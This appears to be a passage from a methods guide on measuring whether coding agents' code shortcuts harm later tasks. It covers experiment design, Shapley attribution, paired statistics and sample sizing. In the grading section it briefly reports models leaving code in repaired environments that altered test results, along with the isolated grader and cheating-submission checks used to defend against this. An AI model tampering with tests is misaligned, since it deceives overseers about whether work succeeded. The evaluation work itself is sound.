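In the nushell examples, an experimenter could run this kind of test by restoring the deleted loop function in the agent's code, then rerunning a later task that needs to know whether a command is inside a loop. If the success rate rises, the deletion hurt the agent's performance on that task. The deletion's effect on the whole project also depends on how often such tasks come up. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* makes the same distinction for outdated instructions, where the total harm depends on the harm from each encounter and the number of encounters.

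A literature search found no study that changes a single shortcut in an agent's earlier code and then reruns a later step, though several have done part of this. Trivedi and Schmitt edited repositories and reran the same tasks, but they changed hundreds or thousands of rule violations at once. In *SmellBench* (2026), an agent inserts one chosen code smell into clean code, and the benchmark keeps both versions. It tests whether agents can refactor the code, not whether the smell makes a new feature harder to add.

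The tool in *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) looks for restructuring that an agent mixed into a bug fix, and removes or repairs the parts that seem unnecessary or unsafe. More of the patches then compiled and worked correctly, but the study measured this on the same bug fix, not on a later change. Cuadron and Gupta ran the next request after a repair, but the agent making that repair was fixing a mistake and could also change any other code.

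### When two shortcuts interact

Suppose the agent's expense program contains two shortcuts. Shortcut A is the format code scattered over several functions. Shortcut B is that the program refers to the fields of an expense by position, such as "third column", instead of by name. An experimenter builds all four combinations and runs the currency request many times from each:

| Shortcuts in the starting code | Failure rate |
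|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| A only | 18% |
| B only | 16% |
| A and B | 34% |

Together the shortcuts add 24 points. Inserting A into clean code adds 8 points (from 10% to 18%), but removing A from code that has both shortcuts subtracts 18 points (from 34% to 16%). Both numbers are correct because scattered code does more damage when every copy contains column numbers that the new currency field will shift.

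| | Added by insertion | Saved by removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 points | 18 points | 13 points |
| B | 6 points | 16 points | 11 points |
| Sum | 14 points | 34 points | 24 points |

The insertion effects add up to less than the total because they leave out the interaction, the 10 points of harm that occur only when both shortcuts are present (34 − 18 − 16 + 10). The removal effects add up to more than the total because they count those 10 points twice, once for each shortcut.

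The averages in the last column are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a gain among the members of a group. The calculation adds the shortcuts one at a time in every possible order and averages the harm that each one adds when its turn comes. With $k$ shortcuts, the value for shortcut $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!} \left[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \right]$$

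where $S$ runs over every set of shortcuts that doesn't include $i$, $|S|$ is the number of shortcuts in the set, and $f(S)$ is the failure rate when the code contains exactly those shortcuts. With two shortcuts, each set gets a weight of one half, so A's value is (8 + 18)/2 = 13.

Shapley values always add up to the total, so they suit a summary of where the harm came from, but they don't predict the result of any particular repair. If the code contains both shortcuts, repairing A will lower the failure rate by 18 points, to 16%, rather than by A's Shapley value of 13 points. Repairing B afterwards will lower it by only 6 more. A team with time for only one repair should therefore choose A.

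All four states must come from the same base. If the experimenter inserts A into the developers' code but removes it from the agent's, the two effects may differ because the programs differ in other ways. Starting from the agent's code and repairing one or both shortcuts avoids this. It also shows how much harm comes from problems not on the list of shortcuts. If the fully repaired program fails 10% of the time and the developers' program fails 7%, something else in the agent's code may account for the 3-point difference.

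### More shortcuts than anyone can test

Each shortcut can be present or absent, so $k$ shortcuts give $2^k$ starting states. Five shortcuts give 32 states and ten give 1,024. At eight runs per state, ten shortcuts would take 8,192 runs for a single later task.

A smaller design tests each shortcut in only two states, once as the only one present and once as the only one repaired. Including the fully repaired and fully unrepaired programs, $k$ shortcuts require $2k + 2$ states when $k$ is at least three, so ten shortcuts need 22 states and 176 runs. The average of a shortcut's insertion and removal effects equals its Shapley value as long as the shortcuts interact only in pairs. If three or more shortcuts have a joint effect beyond their pairwise effects, the average only approximates the Shapley value. The experimenter can then add the shortcuts in a random sample of orders instead of all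 of them.

Repairing half of the shortcuts at a time, then searching within the half that mattered, takes even fewer runs. This works well when one shortcut causes nearly all the harm. It can mislead when two shortcuts are harmful only together. If they fall into different halves, repairing either half removes all the harm, so each half appears entirely responsible.

### Edits with side effects, and choices that belong together

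An edit rarely changes only the shortcut. Moving the format code into two functions also shortens the program, introduces new names and may accidentally repair the broken delete command. If it did, the experimenter would credit the new structure with the effect of fixing a bug. In one pair of Trivedi and Schmitt's repositories, the messier version had 20% more lines of code than the cleaner one, and in another it had 16% fewer, because duplicating logic lengthens a program while other edits can shorten it. Rerunning the tests after each edit catches some side effects, but not the kind that CodeThread's tests missed.

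A useful control is a neutral edit about the same size as the repair, such as renaming and moving functions while leaving the format code scattered. If the later step improves as much after the neutral edit as after the repair, removing the shortcut didn't cause the improvement. An inserted shortcut should resemble what agents write. Copying its form from an agent's own repository is safer than inventing one, since an invented shortcut may be unusually easy or hard for the follow-on agent to notice.

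Some choices can't be changed separately. In the nushell type checker, the agent grouped types by their input, which meant it had to store the expected type as text. Restoring the structured type would require replacing the grouping method too, so an experimenter has to treat the two decisions as one choice and report one effect.

In other cases, one shortcut can exist only if another does. For example, copies of the format code can't disagree unless the code has been duplicated. The experimenter can repair the disagreement alone or both shortcuts together, but can't remove the duplication and leave the disagreement. To divide the harm between them, the averaging should include only orders in which the duplication comes before the disagreement.

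## Sizing the experiment and reading its result

An experiment with too few later tasks can miss a real effect or greatly overestimate its size. The number of tasks needed depends mainly on the smallest effect that matters and on how often the two starting states give different results. Both are easier to settle before running the experiment than afterward.

### One planned run from start to finish

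Suppose a team wants to know whether agent A's certified code is a worse base for later work than the developers' code. It first writes down the effect it will measure, the list of later tasks, the tests that decide success, the smallest loss that would change its plans, and how it will handle runs that crash. If it picked the tasks after seeing results, it could too easily keep the ones that favour one side. Cuadron and Gupta plan a human review of 80 of their requests this way. They have already fixed the sample, the random seed and the analysis, and the reviewers will see neither the developers' code nor any outcome.

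The team then saves each starting state as a container image, a frozen copy of the files and installed packages, so that every run starts from the same bytes. It runs the hidden tests on each image. All the tests for earlier steps should pass, and the later step's own tests should fail. The second check matters because Cuadron and Gupta found 34 to 61 comparisons per model in which the next request's tests already passed. While building their benchmark, they also ran the tests three times in each state to exclude flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code.

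The images must not contain the answer. A project's git history normally includes the developers' later changes, and the metadata of an installed package can list a future version, so Cuadron and Gupta rebuilt each repository with only the history up to its starting point. In a swap, the two histories should also look alike, because agents read commit messages and may treat a developer's commits differently from their own.

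For each task, the team tosses a coin to decide which starting state to run first, then runs the other soon after with the same provider and settings. If the team did all the reference runs one week and all the others the next, a change in the model's service between the weeks would look like an effect of the code.

Equal limits on time, turns and money are fair only if they reset at the swap. In Cuadron and Gupta's main benchmark, an agent gets a total of two hours of tool time for all 20 requests. Without a reset, an agent continuing from its own fourteenth request would have less time left than one starting fresh from the developers' code.

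Grading should run in an environment the agent has never had access to. Cuadron and Gupta found that some of their environments, which a model had repaired, contained code that altered the test results. They dropped all 32 suspect environments and moved the grader to a separate container, which receives only the project's git data. A skipped, renamed or deleted test counts as a failure. To check the grader, they gave it 20 submissions built to cheat, which all scored 0, and five legitimate but unusual ones, which all scored 1.

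Two extra comparisons test the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which studies models' general behaviour rather than code, adapts a method that compares a model with itself and also includes some changes with known effects. For a swap, the first comparison would be between the reference and an identical copy, which should show no gap. The second could compare the reference with a version in which a function needed by the later step is deliberately broken. If the experiment can't detect that difference, its failure to find debt is only weak evidence that there is none.

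### Counting the pairs

Say the team has 200 later tasks and runs each once from each state:

| | Succeeds from the reference | Fails from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds from A's code | 108 | 18 |
| Fails from A's code | 42 | 32 |

A succeeds on 75% of the tasks from the reference and 63% from its own code, a loss of 12 points. Only the 60 discordant pairs contribute to that loss, because the other 140 tasks came out the same from both states. If $n$ is the number of tasks, $d$ the share of discordant pairs and $\delta$ the effect, the standard error is

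$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 - 0.12^2}{200}} \approx 0.038$$

The 95% interval for the loss extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 5 to 19 points. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated samples would widen it to 3 to 21 points, because it would ignore that a hard task is hard from both states.

The usual significance test for such data, McNemar's test, calculates how often a fair coin tossed 60 times would split at least as unevenly as 42 to 18. This probability, called the p-value, is about 0.3%. An experiment needs at least six discordant pairs to reach the customary 5% threshold, because with five, even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 6%. CodeThread's comparison on FeatBench had 16 tasks per model. If its pairs were discordant as often as in the whole study (18%), it had about three discordant pairs per model and could not have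 reached the threshold, whatever the code was like.

Cuadron and Gupta's comparison of two models shows how much pairing helps, and the same arithmetic applies to comparing two starting states. Of 280 chains, 38 succeeded only with Claude Opus 5.5 and 21 only with Claude Opus 5. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.036, while a test that ignores the pairing gives 0.16. Crashed runs can also matter at this scale. Each model had two to seven chains without a final grade, which Cuadron and Gupta count as failures. Leaving those chains out raises the highest p-value among Claude Opus 5.5's comparisons with the other nine models from 0.036 to 0.048.

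### How many tasks it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent tasks in a paired comparison. In the notation of a swap, it is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{ref}}/K_{\text{ref}} + \sigma^2_{\text{own}}/K_{\text{own}}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

$\delta$ is the smallest effect the team wants to detect, and $K$ is the number of attempts at each task from each state. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the true effect varies from task to task, and the two $\sigma^2$ terms measure random variation between attempts at the same task. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists), the first bracket is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

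With one attempt per state, the second bracket is simply $d - \delta^2$, so a small pilot that estimates the share of discordant pairs is enough for planning:

| Effect to detect | Tasks if 30% of pairs are discordant | Tasks if 15% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 156 | 74 |
| 6 points | 650 | 320 |
| 3 points | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| 1 point | 23,500 | 11,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. By the same formula, CodeThread, with roughly 640 tasks per model, could detect a loss of just under 5 points for a single model, which is about the average loss the study found. Its results for individual models are therefore much less certain than its overall result.

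A small experiment is also misleading when it does reach significance, because it overstates the loss. If the true loss is 3 points and the team has only 200 tasks, a measured loss must be at least about 7.6 points to be significant. The experiment will either find no significant loss or report one at least two and a half times too large.

### More attempts or more tasks

Many discordant pairs are due to chance. When Bjarnason and colleagues gave one open model five tries at each task, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. On the 37% it solved only some of the time, a single run could have gone either way.

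Repeated attempts average out this luck, but they can't remove the differences between tasks. Suppose a team wants to detect a loss of 3 points, 30% of single-run pairs are discordant, and luck accounts for four fifths of the variance:

| Attempts per state | Tasks | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| 2 | 1,560 | 6,240 |
| 4 | 1,040 | 8,320 |
| 8 | 780 | 12,480 |
| Unlimited | 520 | – |

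The experiment needs at least 520 tasks, however many times each one is attempted. If tasks are plentiful, running each one once from each state is most efficient. Repeats make sense when adding a task takes more effort than adding a run, which is often the case here because an agent may need many requests and retries to produce a certified state.

Repeats also don't count as extra tasks in the analysis. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one configuration led another by an average of 0.054 on five tasks. The lead on one task was 0.300, which added 0.060 to the average, more than the whole lead. After three runs of each configuration, the repeats were averaged within each task, leaving five paired observations instead of fifteen. With so few, the 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96.

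Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero does not remove all the luck. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied from run to run, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points in some setups. One model's success rate also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the experiment would be measuring a different agent. Miller advises against temperature zero because it can turn luck into differences between tasks, which no repetition can reduce. For example, a task that succeeds 60% of the time may always succeed at temperature zero, and one that succeeds 40% of the time may never succeed.

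### Tasks from the same project

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks from one repository share code, tests and conventions. In a swap, they may also start from the same early code. If ten later tasks all call one badly written function in A's code, they could all fail, and the experimenter would count one bad choice ten times.

A standard correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tasks per repository and $\rho$ is the correlation between their effects. If the team's 200 tasks came from 20 repositories and $\rho$ were 0.1, the factor would be 1.9. The interval for the 12-point loss would then widen from 5–19 to about 2–22 points. Miller found that such corrections increased standard errors on three question-answering benchmarks by factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1.

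The repository-level bootstrap gets the same protection without an estimate of $\rho$:

1. Draw 20 repositories at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the pairs from each repository drawn, and compute the effect.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If one project produces most of the effect, the result changes sharply whenever resampling omits that project or draws it twice, so the interval widens. For the comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Opus 5, Cuadron and Gupta's bootstrap interval is 0.0 to 11.9 points, while the simple formula gives about 0.7 to 11.4. The correction is small because their 280 chains come from 140 repositories. Resampling can't make up for having very few repositories, such as the seven behind SWE-Milestone's 98 milestones, because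 seven projects provide little information about what an eighth would be like. If a team can choose, taking two tasks from each of 100 projects is better than taking ten from each of 20.

### No difference at 95% success

Suppose A's code makes failures 25% more common. If A fails half the tasks when starting from the reference, its failure rate rises to 62.5%, and about 240 tasks are enough to detect the change. If A fails only 5% when starting from the reference, the rate rises to 6.25%, and detecting the change takes about 5,300 tasks. Both figures assume equally hard tasks and one attempt per state. A null result near 95% success is therefore weak evidence that the code does no harm. Tasks with almost no successful attempts are just as uninformative, as Peng and colleagues note for their own comparison of single steps with whole tasks.

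The remedy is to choose tasks of medium difficulty. The team can make pilot attempts from both starting states and keep the tasks with an average success rate between, say, 30% and 80%. It should then discard the pilot results and run the chosen tasks again, since some will have landed in that range by luck. Piloting only from the reference would favour the reference by keeping tasks that happen to suit that code.

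To show that two starting states are about equally good, the team must name a margin in advance and check that the whole interval lies inside it. Even with suitable tasks, an interval that includes zero isn't enough. With a margin of 3 points, Cuadron and Gupta's intervals for certified code would establish rough equality for only three of the eleven models: Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash. A team that cares only about harm can check just the lower end of the interval. Five models' intervals rule out a loss of 3 points or more on the tasks tested: those three plus GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

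### Noise in cost

Measuring token use avoids the ceiling, but token use is very noisy. In Trivedi and Schmitt's study, the largest of ten identical runs typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the smallest. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 30%, so even with ten runs per side, the comparison on a single task is uncertain by about ±26%.

If the differences on the study's 27 main tasks, which ranged from −47% to +44%, were normally distributed, their average would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, so chance could explain the overall saving of 7%. Detecting a saving that small would take about 85 tasks with ten runs per side, or 340 tasks with one run per side. The second plan needs fewer than half as many runs in total, so on cost, too, it is better to add tasks than to repeat runs.

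### What each pattern suggests

| Result | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A gap from uncertified states, none between certified ones | Unnoticed mistakes do the harm | Whether certification removed the worst code |
| A gap between certified states | Working agent code is harder to extend | Mistakes that the tests missed, and a second reference |
| A gap only when old tests count | Old failures, or new damage to old behaviour | Which tests already failed in the starting state |
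| A gap for weak follow-on agents only | Strong agents can cope with the code | Whether the strong agents are near 100% |
| A gap in cost but not in success | The code causes extra work | Whether the tasks were too easy to fail, and how many runs hit a limit |
| Fewer successes and lower cost from the agent's code | The agent stops early, believing it has finished | The cost of successful and failed runs separately |
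| More successes from the agent's own code | The agent had already done part of the later step | Whether the later tests passed before the run |
| A gap in one or two projects only | A few harmful choices | The code of those projects |
| No gap, with success near 95% or near zero | The tasks can't reveal an effect | Tasks of medium difficulty |
| A gap between two copies of the reference | A fault in the experiment, or chance | Run order, settings and grading |

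The gaps in this table should be differences that the experiment measured directly. For example, a significant loss for a weak agent and a non-significant one for a strong agent don't show that the two losses differ. The team has to calculate the difference between the losses and put an interval around it.

### Before accepting a claim about debt

The number of comparisons behind a claim helps a reader judge it, because in twenty comparisons with no real effects, one p-value will fall below the 5% threshold on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects for every comparison the experimenter ran, including those left out of the report. One of its methods, Holm's, tests the smallest p-value against 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest against 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. In Cuadron and Gupta's ranking of models, 26 of 45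 pairs differ significantly without this correction and 17 with it.

The correction changes their authorship results more. The smallest of the eleven p-values is 0.01, for Claude Opus 5, and Holm's method would require it to be below 0.0045. So none of the three significant losses on certified code would remain individually significant after the correction.

The 13.1-point drop reported in the abstract of *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* also needs this kind of check. It is the largest of sixteen results, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. The study's average loss is a better guide to what another team would find. Still, the drop is probably not just chance. It is a net loss of 34 tasks out of 259, and even if 40% of the pairs were discordant, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand comparisons.

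That calculation treats the 259 tasks as independent, but they come from at most 11 projects. A reader who wants to rely on the 13.1 points should ask for the confidence interval from a bootstrap that resamples whole projects, and for the result with each project left out in turn.
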